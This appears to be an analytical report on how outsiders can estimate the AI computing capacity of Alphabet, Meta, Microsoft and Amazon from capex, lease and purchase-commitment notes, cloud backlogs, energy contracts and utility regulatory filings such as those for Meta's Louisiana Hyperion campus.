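The formula assumes that a company buys buildings and chips in matching amounts. Alphabet's 60/40 split can be used to test this for the September quarter. At $35 billion per gigawatt, $31 billion of servers would fill about 0.9 GW, while the other $20.5 billion would build about 1.4 GW of data centers at $15 billion per gigawatt. The true gap may be smaller, because some of the $20.5 billion goes to networking equipment and cheaper TPUs would let the server spending fill more than 0.9 GW. But the split is consistent with Alphabet constructing buildings for chips it will buy in 2027.

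In that situation, the combined cost of $50 billion per gigawatt gives an estimate between the other two, about 1.0 GW if all the spending was for AI. This overstates the computing Alphabet could run soon and understates the space it will have later. The server figure is the better guide for the next few quarters, and the building figure is more useful for forecasting beyond that.

Chips can also arrive before the electricity to run them, so capex can include servers that are still in storage and use no power. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, named power, land and supply chains as constraints on computing capacity and expected supply to stay tight all year.

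Replacing old servers with AI chips in the same building causes a different error, because the company pays for the chips but may add no gigawatts. With $35 billion of chips, it could refit a full gigawatt of existing data centers, and the formula would give 0.7 GW of new capacity. The company's total power draw would barely change, but its AI compute would grow by a gigawatt.

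## Leases, purchase commitments and rented computing

Capital expenditure covers what a company has already bought. The notes to the same accounts list buildings it has agreed to rent, equipment it has agreed to buy, and computing that customers have agreed to pay for. These sums are now far larger than a year's capital expenditure, and some of the contracts run for decades. Some also cover chips that other firms own, so anyone adding up the sums can easily count the same chips twice.

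### Leases that have not started

A lease commences when the landlord hands over a usable building, whatever the date on the contract. Until then, the lease note in a company's filing gives the undiscounted sum of all future payments, as Sean (2026) explains in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, written for the investment site Second Order.

| Company | Leases not yet commenced ($ billion) | Date | Earlier figure ($ billion) |
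|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 355.7 | September 30, 2026 | 58.1 a year before |
| Microsoft | 329.1 | June 30, 2026 | 196.6 three months before |
| Amazon | 164.9 | September 30, 2026 | 96.4 nine months before |
| Alphabet | 130.5 | September 30, 2026 | 42.6 a year before |

*Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the September figures. Meta's total grew sixfold from the year-earlier figure on the data site opencapital.sh, and Alphabet's tripled from the year-earlier figure in Fortune (2026). Meta's total was about $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to btw.media, so about $77 billion of its increase came in the September quarter.

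Microsoft's September figure is probably higher than the one in the table. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) put the total for these four companies and Oracle at $1.09 trillion in August, and Sean put it at $1.304 trillion in November. Meta and Alphabet account for about $122 billion of the $214 billion increase, leaving about $92 billion for the other three. If Reuters used June figures for all five companies and the remaining growth was all Microsoft's, Microsoft had about $420 billion of these leases by the end of September.

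None of the four companies gives the percentage of its leases that are for data centers. Microsoft describes its leases as "primarily" for data centers, and Alphabet's are mostly for data centers and energy. Meta lists data centers, energy infrastructure, colocation space and network infrastructure. For these three, "more than half" is a safe reading, but the wording supports nothing more precise. Amazon reports a single total, which could include warehouses and shops.

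The length of a lease affects the total commitments reported in the note as much as the size of the building. A data center that rents for $100 million a year adds $500 million on a five-year lease and $2 billion on a twenty-year one. Amazon's *Commitments and Contingencies* note lists $96.4 billion in such commitments at the end of 2025, 64% of which falls due after 2030.

The rent may also include the chips. Suppose a landlord spends $15 billion on a 1 GW building without chips and charges a tenth of that each year. A 15-year lease then comes to $22.5 billion. If the landlord also supplies the chips, raising the total cost to $50 billion, it might charge $12 billion a year to recover its costs and make a profit, or $60 billion over five years. Microsoft's $329.1 billion would pay for about 15 GW without chips but only 5.5 GW with them.

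Microsoft plans to expand its data-center capacity from about 12 GW to more than 38 GW by 2032, according to 鲍's *微软新增逾1300亿美元数据中心租约，计划将算力扩大逾两倍*. On these assumptions, its June leases would supply between a fifth and just over half of the extra 26 GW. The 12 GW starting point is far above Microsoft's average draw of 4.2 GW in the year to June 2025, and above the 5.2 GW that average would reach after another year of growth at 24%. Data centers rarely run at full capacity and take time to fill with servers, but the gap may also include rented computing that Microsoft leaves out of its electricity total.

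A change in accounting estimates can move leases in or out of capex. Under US rules, a lease is a finance lease if it covers most of a building's remaining life, which many companies take to mean at least 75%. Microsoft's headline capex includes finance leases but excludes operating leases. A 15-year lease on a building with a 15-year life meets the 75% threshold. At the start of fiscal 2027, Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centers to 25 years, so the same lease covers only 60% and can become an operating lease. btw.media reports that the change cut Microsoft's expected capex for calendar 2026 from roughly $190 billion to $175 billion, with no change in its underlying investment.

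The total in the lease note can fall while a company is expanding. If $20 billion of leases commence in a quarter and the company signs $15 billion of new ones, the total falls by $5 billion even though the company has gained data centers. Delays keep the total higher, because a lease stays in the note while the landlord waits for a grid connection.

### Purchase commitments

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later, such as servers, energy or computing from another cloud company. Companies disclose these contracts under different rules, which Sean compares:

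| Company | Total at September 30, 2026 ($ billion) | What the total includes | Where the quantity or price can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 924.4 | Servers, components, energy, content licences, open purchase orders | Generally counts the maximum |
| Meta | 454.5 | Cloud computing, servers, network equipment, energy, consumer hardware | Counts the minimum |
| Amazon | 254.4 | Property and equipment (159.6); energy, digital content and software (94.8) | Counts the minimum |
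| Microsoft | no total in its quarterly filing | – | – |

Suppose Alphabet, Meta and Amazon each sign a contract for 100,000 to 200,000 chips at $30,000 each. Alphabet would report the maximum, $6 billion, while Meta and Amazon would report the minimum, $3 billion. Amazon also leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel, whereas Alphabet adds $122.3 billion to its longer-term commitments, most of it in open orders. Alphabet's total being twice Meta's is therefore weak evidence that it will buy twice as much.

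Alphabet's supply agreements, which run through 2032, secure production capacity for components for both its inventory and its own data centers. Alphabet sells some TPU systems, so other companies will own some of the hardware it has agreed to buy, and that part won't add to Alphabet's own computing.

Growth within one company is easier to interpret. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) lists $237.67 billion of commitments at the end of March, so the company's total nearly doubled in six months. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) describes most of the September total as tied to AI infrastructure. Amazon's commitments for energy, content and software grew more slowly, by 12% in nine months.

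Payments due soon are more useful for estimating computing than the full totals. Alphabet owes $213.4 billion within 12 months, a third more than its capex over the past four quarters. This amount fits with rising investment, but it also includes energy and content. Meta has $121.4 billion due in 2027. Amazon's contracts for property and equipment come to $63.9 billion for that year, less than a third of its 2026 capex guidance of $200 billion. This doesn't mean that Amazon plans to cut spending, because a company can order much of its equipment closer to delivery.

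### Contracted revenue

Cloud companies also report *contracted revenue*, which customers have agreed to pay for services they have not yet received. They call it backlog or "remaining performance obligation". Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* reports a backlog of $678 billion from commercial customers in June 2026, up 84% from $368 billion a year earlier. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a backlog of $496 billion that month, about 2.5 times its level a year earlier, according to VectorShift.

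Alphabet had a backlog of $567.7 billion in September 2026, Rijo reports. That is about 3.7 times the $155 billion that Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) gave for Google Cloud alone. The newer figure covers all of Alphabet, but the company describes its backlog as primarily related to Google Cloud, so the difference in scope should be small. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, and its customers rarely sign comparable long-term contracts.

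A large backlog shows demand for computing capacity that may not have been built yet. But it also includes other products, such as Microsoft's office software, and a few customers can dominate it. Of the $310 billion that Microsoft added to its backlog over the year, $233 billion came in the December 2025 quarter, after OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its total backlog. If OpenAI renegotiated, the backlog could fall sharply without Microsoft switching off any chips.

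Crux AI may not be an independent customer of Alphabet. Google owns a minority stake in it, and its contract makes up $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog, according to Rijo.

### Meta's contract with Nebius

Specialist cloud providers such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale mainly rent out AI chips. The large cloud companies compete with them but are also among their biggest customers, because renting from a provider that already has chips and power gets them computing capacity sooner than constructing a new building.

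One such contract appears in Meta's September filing. Meta must buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud computing over five years, but the amount shrinks if the provider sells the capacity to someone else. These terms match an agreement that Nebius, a Dutch company listed in New York, announced in March 2026. It has two parts:

- Meta rents $12 billion of dedicated computing over five years, with deliveries from early 2027.
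- Nebius builds further clusters of chips for other customers, and Meta buys whatever it can't sell, up to about $15 billion.

The $12 billion is contracted revenue for Nebius, but it will have to pay for the chips first, so the same equipment will also appear in its capex. The second part works like insurance for Nebius, because Meta covers capacity that other customers don't buy. If Nebius sells $10 billion of that capacity to startups, Meta's maximum commitment falls to about $5 billion, but the number of chips stays the same.

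The $12 billion is harder to find in Meta's accounts because dedicated servers could be either a lease or a service, and Meta's notes group contracts together. The contract is a lease if Meta decides how specific equipment runs and gets nearly all of its output. Otherwise it is a service and belongs with the purchase commitments. Neither total includes the conditional $14.72 billion. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元 主要投向AI算力与基础设施* (2026) puts Meta's combined commitments at about $825 billion, which includes the conditional amount in full.

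At the assumed rent of $12 billion per gigawatt per year, the dedicated part of the contract would pay for about 0.2 GW. A stated capacity would be better than this estimate, but the contract's headline value is in dollars.

Providers often rent their buildings too. At the end of 2025 CoreWeave had signed leases worth $38.5 billion that had not yet begun, with terms of five to seventeen years. A provider with a seventeen-year lease and a five-year customer contract has to find new customers for the last twelve years. The customer can add computing without committing to the building for its whole life.

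### The venture behind Meta's Louisiana campus

Meta used a different structure for Hyperion, its campus in Louisiana. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture owned 80% by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and 20% by Meta. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and the venture expected to spend about $27 billion on buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and networking. The venture covers only part of the investment in the whole campus, which the state of Louisiana puts at more than $50 billion.

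Meta agreed to rent the buildings for an initial four years once they are finished, with options to extend. It also gave the venture a *residual value guarantee* for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to pay the venture the difference, up to a cap.

If Meta left when the guaranteed value was $20 billion and the campus was worth $14 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion, provided the guarantee's other conditions applied and the cap was at least that high. The guarantee gives lenders protection that a four-year lease alone would not. The debt still yielded 6.58% when the venture's financing vehicle issued it, which Fortune (2025) describes as closer to the level of high-yield bonds.

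The pieces of the project end up in different parts of Meta's accounts:

| Part of the project | Where an outsider should look |
|---|---|
| Buildings and their power equipment | The venture's balance sheet |
| Meta's 20% stake | Meta's investments |
| Rent for the first four years | Leases not yet commenced, until the buildings open |
| Residual value guarantee | The notes, unless a payment becomes probable |
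| Chips that Meta buys for the campus | Meta's capex |

The venture's debt stays off Meta's balance sheet because Meta doesn't consolidate the venture, or count its assets and debts as Meta's own. Under US rules, a company must consolidate this kind of entity if it directs the activities that matter most to the entity's results and also stands to share significantly in its gains or losses. Meta bears some of the risk through its stake and guarantee, so the accounting depends mainly on who directs those activities. That is a matter of judgment, and the accounting treatment doesn't affect how many chips are in the buildings.

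The four-year term also makes Hyperion look small among Meta's leases. If the rent were $3 billion a year, the project would add $12 billion to the note, compared with $60 billion under a 20-year lease. Meta's capex excludes construction that the venture pays for, so an outsider relying on capex would see spending on chips but not on the building that houses them.

### When rented chips drop out of the electricity total

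Hyperion's electricity should still reach Meta's sustainability report, because Meta includes leased data centers where it runs the servers. The Nebius contract may work differently. Under the operational control rule, the result depends on who runs the equipment:

| Arrangement | Electricity in the renter's total? | Renter's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a building and runs its own servers | Yes | Mostly Scope 2 |
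| Rents servers and operates them itself | Yes | Mostly Scope 2 |
| Buys computing on servers the provider operates | No | Scope 3 |

When a company rents computing, the provider counts the electricity and the renter reports only an estimate of the emissions, often based on what it paid. That estimate is part of a much larger Scope 3 category, so an outsider can't convert it into megawatt-hours.

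If Nebius operates 0.2 GW for Meta at full power all year, the chips will use about 1.75 TWh. That is 7% of Meta's estimated electricity use in 2025, and none of it would appear in Meta's total. If Meta bought the same chips and ran them in its own building, its reported electricity use would jump even though it had no more computing than before.

The same rule applies when the four companies rent out computing, so adding their electricity totals should cause little double counting if they all apply the rule the same way. Undercounting is the bigger risk, because if a specialist provider publishes no electricity total, the public figures omit the computing it runs for Meta or Microsoft.

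### One cluster in four sets of accounts

Money is much easier to double-count than electricity. Suppose a property developer spends $1 billion on a building, and a specialist provider fills it with $3 billion of chips and servers. The provider agrees to pay the property developer $1.5 billion in rent. A cloud company agrees to pay the provider $6 billion for the computing, and an AI developer agrees to pay the cloud company $8 billion.

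The spending and commitments total $19.5 billion, although the facility cost $4 billion. Including the contracted revenue of the cloud company and the provider would add another $14 billion.

Double counting can continue after the chips are running. The provider has already included them in its capex. If its contract with the cloud company qualifies as a finance lease, and the cloud company reports capex the way Microsoft does, the cloud company will add the value of the equipment to its own figure. Using only Microsoft's cash purchases avoids this, but it also excludes leased buildings that may not be in any other sampled company's figures.

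Rijo reports that Alphabet had $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment in September 2026. If a tenant fails to pay its rent, Alphabet may have to cover it. The guarantee and the tenant's lease cover the same rent, so adding them together counts the same building twice. Alphabet's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists $5.7 billion of guarantees at the end of 2025, all for power equipment. The two figures may not cover the same types of guarantee, but the gap suggests that Alphabet now supports far more construction by other firms.

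An outsider can avoid most double counting by assigning each chip to the company that owns it and counting it only when that company pays for it. Leases and purchase commitments then help estimate how much computing is coming and who will use it, but they don't add to the count of existing chips.

### Computing outside the four companies' reports

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own roughly 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Epoch could trace only 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners. If that proportion also holds for computing power, other identified owners have about 18%, and 22% has no known owner.

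The four companies' share could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 82%, depending on who owns the untraced chips. The top of that range is unlikely. These companies buy in very large quantities that are comparatively easy to trace, so most of the untraced chips probably belong to smaller or more secretive buyers. Jefferies puts the four companies' share of data-center capacity among 15 leading firms at two-thirds, which is consistent with a share in the sixties, although its figure includes ordinary computing and leaves out smaller firms. Companies outside the group probably own between 30% and 40% of AI compute, though the four rent some of it.

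Oracle, one of the largest of these outside companies, files the same quarterly and annual reports as the four. It says "substantially all" of its lease commitments are related to data centers, a stronger statement than any of the four makes. If Microsoft's leases came to no more than $420 billion in September, Oracle's came to at least $230 billion, more than Amazon's or Alphabet's. Many of Oracle's data centers will serve OpenAI, so an outside analyst estimating OpenAI's future computing has to read Oracle's filings as well as Microsoft's.

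CoreWeave files full accounts too, and Nebius publishes its results as a listed company. Nscale filed for a US listing in September 2026, making its finances public for the first time. xAI builds and runs its own large clusters, but it is now part of SpaceX, so even complete SpaceX accounts would mix spending on chips with spending on rockets and satellites.

The Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed and publish their capital spending, but ByteDance, one of China's largest buyers of AI chips, is private. Some Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. A count based on ownership assigns those chips to the company that rents them out, even though the Chinese company uses them.

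Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. It now has to file quarterly and annual reports. If its financial year ends in December, the first annual report is due by about the end of March 2027. The notes should include its leases and its commitments to buy computing, which outsiders can compare with the backlogs at Amazon and Google. For example, VectorShift mentions multi-year, multi-gigawatt commitments from Anthropic for Amazon's Trainium chips.

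Most of that computing already belongs to the cloud companies, so adding it to their totals would count it twice. Facilities that Anthropic leases or equips itself will add new information to a worldwide count. It signed its first data-center lease in Australia in September 2026. If it fills such buildings with its own chips, the chips will appear in Anthropic's capex, but their electricity use will not appear in any of the four companies' totals.

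## Power purchase agreements and other energy contracts

Companies usually announce their energy contracts in gigawatts, the unit they also use for data centers, but the two figures can differ widely. In 2025 Google signed contracts for more than 12 GW of clean energy, its largest annual total, according to Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). Its data centers drew about 4.8 GW on average that year. The 12 GW is the most the contracted plants and batteries could deliver at once, and new plants can take years to open.

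### What each type of contract shows

Under a physical PPA, the company takes delivery of a plant's power, so the plant is normally on the same regional grid as some of the company's facilities. A financial PPA, often called a *virtual PPA*, involves only cash, so a company with data centers in Virginia can sign one with a solar farm in Texas.

Under a *green tariff*, a utility buys clean power and resells it to a customer on terms that the regulator approves. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) describes one in Nevada, where NV Energy is to buy 115 MW from a geothermal project and resell it to Google. The customer has to be in the utility's service area, so the contract narrows down where the computers are.

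A power plant beside a data center shows exactly where the electricity is used. Its capacity is only a rough guide to the data center's load, because the operator needs spare units for breakdowns and the site may also draw power from the grid.

The *electric service agreement*, under which a utility supplies the data center itself, is the contract that matters most for estimating computing. It typically sets how much power the customer can draw, when service begins and the minimum the customer must pay. Companies rarely publish these agreements.

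| Contract | Where are the computers? | When will they run? | How much power will they use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical PPA | Probably on the same grid | Gives only the plant's start date | Gives only the plant's size |
| Virtual PPA | No indication | No indication | No indication |
| Green tariff | In the utility's service area | Rough indication at best | Rough indication at best |
| Separate certificates | At most, the country or market | Only after the fact | Only the amount the company chose to cover |
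| On-site generation | At the plant | Around the plant's start date | Rough guide, from the plant's size |
| Electric service agreement | Exact site | Start date, often with a schedule for growth | Contracted maximum, usually confidential |

A headline total can combine several types of contract. Google's 12 GW includes PPAs, energy storage agreements and agreements that supply it with certificates. Batteries add to such a total but generate no electricity.

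### Contracted gigawatts and actual load

A plant's average output is its capacity multiplied by its capacity factor. The table uses typical capacity factors to show how much 12 GW of each plant type would produce, and how much capacity of each type would match an average draw of 4.8 GW.

| Type of plant | Capacity factor | Average output of 12 GW | Output in a year | Capacity needed to match 4.8 GW |
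|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 25% | 3.0 GW | 26 TWh | 19 GW |
| Wind | 35% | 4.2 GW | 37 TWh | 14 GW |
| Nuclear | 92% | 11.0 GW | 97 TWh | 5.2 GW |

The same announced capacity could therefore support between 3 GW and 11 GW of steady computing. Google's contracts are mostly at the lower end of that range, since renewables make up 83% of the capacity S&P Global tracks for it.

S&P Global counts nearly 35 GW of contracts for Google. In a statement published by PJM (2026), which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, Google reports "more than 22 gigawatts" over more than a decade. If that figure stops at the end of 2024, adding the 12 GW signed in 2025 gives 34 GW, close to S&P Global's count. At an average capacity factor of 30%, 35 GW would produce about 92 TWh a year, more than twice what Google used in 2025, which suggests that many of the plants are not yet running.

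New contracts don't grow at the same pace as computing. Google contracted for eight times as much clean energy in 2025 as in 2019, while its electricity use rose about 3.5-fold.

Microsoft separates contracts from working plants more clearly. In *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative*, company executives Nakagawa and Walsh report that Microsoft has contracted 40 GW of new renewable energy since 2020, of which 19 GW was online at the end of 2025. They expect the rest to come online over the following five years.

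In fiscal 2025 Microsoft matched 34.5 TWh of its electricity use with renewable power, an average of 3.9 GW. That is 21% of the 19 GW online and 10% of the 40 GW contracted. The 21% is not a true capacity factor, because the fiscal year ended six months before the working plants were counted, and some may have opened in between. The 34.5 TWh also excludes renewable power that Microsoft applies to Scope 3 emissions.

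At a capacity factor of 25%, Microsoft's 40 GW would supply 10 GW on average, compared with the more than 38 GW of data centers the company plans to have by 2032.

Some contracts also set only an upper limit on capacity. Google's agreement with the energy company Brookfield covers "up to" 3 GW of hydropower, but the contracts S&P Global describes for specific plants total 670 MW.

The location of the plants can be just as misleading. S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026) reports that about 60% of the Amazon solar and wind capacity it tracks is in the US, which leaves around 14 GW abroad, including more than 3.9 GW in Spain. Yet only about 1 GW of Amazon's self-built computing capacity is outside the US. The comparison is rough because Amazon also leases data centers and runs warehouses abroad, but mapping its computing from its energy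 contracts would put far too much of it in Europe.

### How Google and Microsoft reach 100% renewable

Google claims to match 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy over the year. The regional figures in the schedules that Ernst & Young reviewed look quite different:

| Region, 2025 | Electricity used (TWh) | Renewable electricity allocated (TWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 32.15 | 28.99 | 90% |
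| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 6.31 | 5.99 | 95% |
| Latin America | 0.64 | 0.53 | 82% |
| Asia Pacific | 4.49 | 0.68 | 15% |
| World | 43.59 | 36.19 | 83% |

Google reaches 100% because its global calculation counts renewable electricity no matter where Google buys it. When it can't buy enough in one market, it buys a surplus elsewhere. Asia Pacific accounts for 3.8 TWh of the 7.4 TWh gap in the table, and surpluses from other markets presumably cover the whole gap.

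The calculation starts with 10.58 TWh of renewable power already in the ordinary grid supply, plus a small amount from Google's own sites. Contracts cover the remaining 32.99 TWh. That figure is only the amount Google needed to reach 100%, not a measure of how much the contracted plants produced, so an outsider can't divide it by Google's contracted gigawatts to find a capacity factor.

Microsoft uses a similar method. The 34.5 TWh from contracts and its own generation covers 93% of its electricity use, and the renewable share of ordinary grid power brings the total to 100%. In fiscal 2024 the total was 78%. The renewable supply Microsoft counted therefore grew by nearly 60% in a year when its electricity use grew by 24%, so growth in renewable supply would have been a poor guide to growth in computing.

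Annual matching also ignores the time of day. Suppose a data center draws a steady 100 MW, or 2,400 MWh a day, and its owner buys the output of a solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours a day. The daily totals match, but the data center can use only 800 MWh of the solar power as it is generated, and other plants have to supply the remaining 1,600 MWh it needs.

*Hourly matching* counts only the 800 MWh, which gives 33% in this example. Google also reports the share of its data centers' electricity that is carbon-free hour by hour. S&P Global puts it at 65% in 2025, down from 66% in 2024, and at 13% in Asia Pacific. The hourly share is better evidence about the power plants that serve the computers than the annual claim is. But it doesn't show the size of the load, because a 10 MW data center and a 1 GW one can have the same percentage.

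A company that claims 100% renewable energy can still use fossil fuels at a particular site. Axios reports that Microsoft is developing at least two data centers, in Texas and West Virginia, that will rely on natural gas.

### Nuclear contracts

A reactor runs near full power for most of the year, so the capacity in a nuclear contract is closer to the load it could serve than the capacity in a wind or solar contract. In October 2025 Google agreed to buy power for 25 years from Duane Arnold, a 615 MW plant in Iowa that its owner, NextEra Energy, shut down in 2020 and plans to restart. At a capacity factor of 92%, the plant would produce about 5.0 TWh a year, or 12% of what Google's data centers used in 2025.

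The American Public Power Association reports that Google will buy only part of the plant's output and a local cooperative will buy the rest on the same terms. If the cooperative took a fifth, for instance, Google's share would be 492 MW.

The start date is uncertain too. NextEra executives said the plant could restart as soon as the end of 2028, according to S&P Global (2025). E&E News' *Google, NextEra strike deal to restart Iowa nuclear plant* gives a target of the first quarter of 2029. In September 2026 the government closed a loan of up to $1.9 billion for the project, but the restart still needed the nuclear regulator's approval, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026).

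Even a firm restart date for the plant wouldn't show when new computers will start running, because Google already operates data centers in Iowa and some of the plant's output could cover their existing electricity use.

E&E News reports that NextEra asked federal regulators in July 2025 to restore the plant's right to use its old grid connection, three months before it announced the deal with Google. Readers of the filing could have learned then that NextEra was preparing a restart, though not necessarily who would buy the power.

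Amazon's contract with Talen Energy originally tied a data center much more closely to a power plant. In February 2024 Amazon announced it was buying Talen's data-center campus beside the 2.5 GW Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It planned to take power *behind the meter*, directly from the plant instead of through the public grid. Regulators blocked the arrangement because it might affect other customers.

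Amazon later signed a 20-year PPA for 1,920 MW delivered over the grid. The power can also go to Amazon's other facilities in Pennsylvania, so outsiders can't attribute all of it to the campus. At a 92% capacity factor, 1,920 MW of nuclear capacity would produce about 15.5 TWh a year, roughly a quarter of the estimated 57 to 60 TWh that Amazon's data centers used in 2025, based on the company's emissions.

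The more recent deal at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas gives more detail about a single site. Vistra, which owns the plant, agreed in February 2026 to supply up to 1.2 GW behind the meter to a campus that Amazon plans next door. The contract doesn't show how quickly Amazon will fill the buildings.

These two deals account for about 3.1 GW of the 8.2 GW of nuclear capacity that S&P Global attributes to Amazon. Most of the rest would come from small reactors that X-energy, a company Amazon has invested in, has yet to deploy. The first project using them would have a capacity of 320 MW. The 8.2 GW total therefore overstates the nuclear power that data centers are likely to get in the next few years.

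Microsoft's main nuclear contract is for 835 MW from the Crane plant in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, which has to restart first. Microsoft also has a much more speculative agreement for 50 MW of fusion power. S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) gives a target of 2028 for the fusion plant, though no company has yet sold electricity from fusion.

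### What the Louisiana filings reveal about Meta's campus

A utility that wants to build power plants for a new customer usually needs a regulator's approval. To get it, the utility has to explain what it will build and who will pay, and opponents can question its evidence. The resulting documents can contain details that neither the utility nor the customer would normally announce.

The utility Entergy Louisiana asked state regulators to approve three gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus. The customer in the case is Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary, so anyone searching only for Meta's name could miss some of the documents. Kunkel (2025), an energy consultant, testified against the application on behalf of two nonprofits. The public version of her testimony gives some important figures and blacks out others:

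| Public | Redacted |
|---|---|
| Three gas plants with a total capacity of 2,262 MW | The data center's expected load in megawatts |
| Planned start dates: two plants in December 2028, one in December 2029 | The data center's load factor (average draw as a share of peak) |
| A service agreement of 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions | Its share of Entergy's total electricity demand |
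| Meta's decision to increase the load, which reopened negotiations | The size of the increase |
| Entergy's current annual revenue requirement of $3.3 billion | The percentage that the new infrastructure would add |

The capacity of the gas plants gives a rough idea of the missing load. If the three plants served only the campus and Entergy kept 12% spare capacity, they could support a load of about 2.0 GW. The real load could be higher, because Entergy also planned to buy electricity on the market for Meta and its other power plants could contribute. It could also be lower if Entergy wanted some of the new capacity for other customers.

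Other parties sometimes disclose figures that help outsiders estimate a redacted load. A group of large industrial customers told regulators that the data center would raise Entergy's electricity needs in Louisiana by roughly 30%, S&P Global reports. Anyone who can find Entergy's existing demand elsewhere can apply that percentage to it. If existing demand were 7 GW, for example, the data center would add about 2.1 GW.

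The headline of the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Meta, Entergy Move To Force Approval For 2.3 Gw A.I. Data Center* describes the campus as 2.3 GW. This figure matches the gas plants' rounded capacity, so it may not be an independent estimate of the campus's load.

The Alliance, one of the nonprofits that Kunkel represented, complained that Meta was not a formal party to the case and that the details of its agreement remained confidential. Lawyers and experts in the case could see more of the details under confidentiality rules but couldn't publish them. Meta has a commercial reason for secrecy, since competitors could use its electricity load to estimate how many chips it plans to install.

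The service agreement is still stronger evidence of future computing than a typical clean-energy contract. Entergy designed Meta's minimum monthly charges to cover the cost of the new plants during the first 15 years, so Meta would owe money even if it ran few computers. Glick (2025), another expert witness, examined whether those charges would cover the full cost of serving Meta. The 15-year term is also much longer than Meta's initial four-year lease on the buildings, so the lease is a poor guide to how long Meta expects to use the site.

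Regulators approved the three plants in August 2025. Later, in Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, the nonprofits asked for an investigation of Meta's new financing arrangement for the campus. They had already warned that material changes to the service agreement could put other customers at risk.

Filings can also become outdated when a project grows quickly. In a motion filed that same month, Entergy Louisiana (2025) still described Meta's investment as at least $10 billion, while the state now puts it at more than $50 billion.

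The campus's power supply plan has also expanded since then. In March 2026 Entergy and Meta announced seven more gas plants, up to 2,500 MW of solar and about 240 miles of transmission lines, according to the Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026). Entergy began its own announcement by saying that it expects the agreement to save other customers $2 billion over 20 years.

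If the seven plants are on average as large as the first three, the ten together will have about 7.5 GW of capacity. That is consistent with Meta's plan for 5 GW of computing equipment at Hyperion, which would draw 6 GW at a PUE of 1.2, leaving some capacity to spare. The solar farms would add only about 0.6 GW of average output.

### Power plants at the data center

Developers increasingly put power plants beside data centers to avoid waiting for a grid connection. In March 2026, three senators wrote to Meta about two gas-powered projects, the 400 MW Socrates project in Ohio and one of up to 1 GW in El Paso, Texas. They asked what kind of turbines Meta would use (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, 2026). The type of turbine affects estimates of the load, because an operator with a few large turbines may need to keep a greater share of capacity in reserve than one with many small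 generators.

The Ohio figure may include the 200 MW plant that state regulators approved for Meta, so adding the two could count the same generators twice.

Permits can reveal a plant before the company discusses it, but they may be in another firm's name. In November 2025 Google announced a data center in Armstrong County, Texas. Citing local news, *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* traces it to a site where the developer Crusoe had already started construction. The paper also reports that in January 2026 Crusoe applied for an air permit for 933 MW of gas generation there and asked the state's utility commission to approve an arrangement with a nearby wind farm.

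Cleanview's *Google Is Considering Natural Gas Without Carbon Capture* describes gas as an option that Google is considering, and a permit application is not a final decision to build. The 933 MW is therefore best treated as a sign of how large the site could become.

At another Texas site, Google plans an 850 MW data center beside 600 MW of solar and 945 MW of wind, in partnership with the power company AES. The two plants have a combined capacity of 1,545 MW but would average about 480 MW at the capacity factors used above. That is 57% of what the data center would draw at full power, so the site would need other electricity even if none of the wind or solar power went to waste.

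The main advantage for Google may be speed. Large power users in Texas were waiting to connect 225 GW of demand at the end of 2025, according to Cleanview's *Google Is Proving You Don't Need On-Site Gas*. The documents Cleanview found suggest that Google will avoid that queue by sharing AES's existing grid connection. The wind farm should start operating in August 2027, but that is only a rough guide to when the computers will start.

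Google's purchase of Intersect takes this approach further. S&P Global reports that the deal gave Google several gigawatts of planned energy projects and the ability to build data centers together with their own power plants. If Google owns a plant, it may have no outside PPA to announce, so researchers would have to look for the project in air permits, land records and applications to connect to the grid.

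### Who tracks the contracts

Corporate purchases of clean energy worldwide fell in 2025 for the first time in almost a decade, to 55.9 GW, according to BloombergNEF figures cited in Verdantix's *When 100% Renewable Isn't The Whole Story* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta accounted for nearly half. Google signed contracts for a record amount that year and its electricity use rose by more than a third, so the worldwide total is a poor measure of demand for computing.

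S&P Global's count for Google is about a quarter of its total for the four companies, so that total is around 140 GW. BloombergNEF's cumulative figure, which Nakagawa and Walsh cite, is nearly 200 GW for more than 200 companies since 2008. Together, these figures would give the four companies about 70% of everything purchased since 2008, well above their share in 2025. The two firms probably count different kinds of deals. S&P Global's total for Amazon, for instance, includes reactors that don't exist yet. S&P Global's figures are also more recent.

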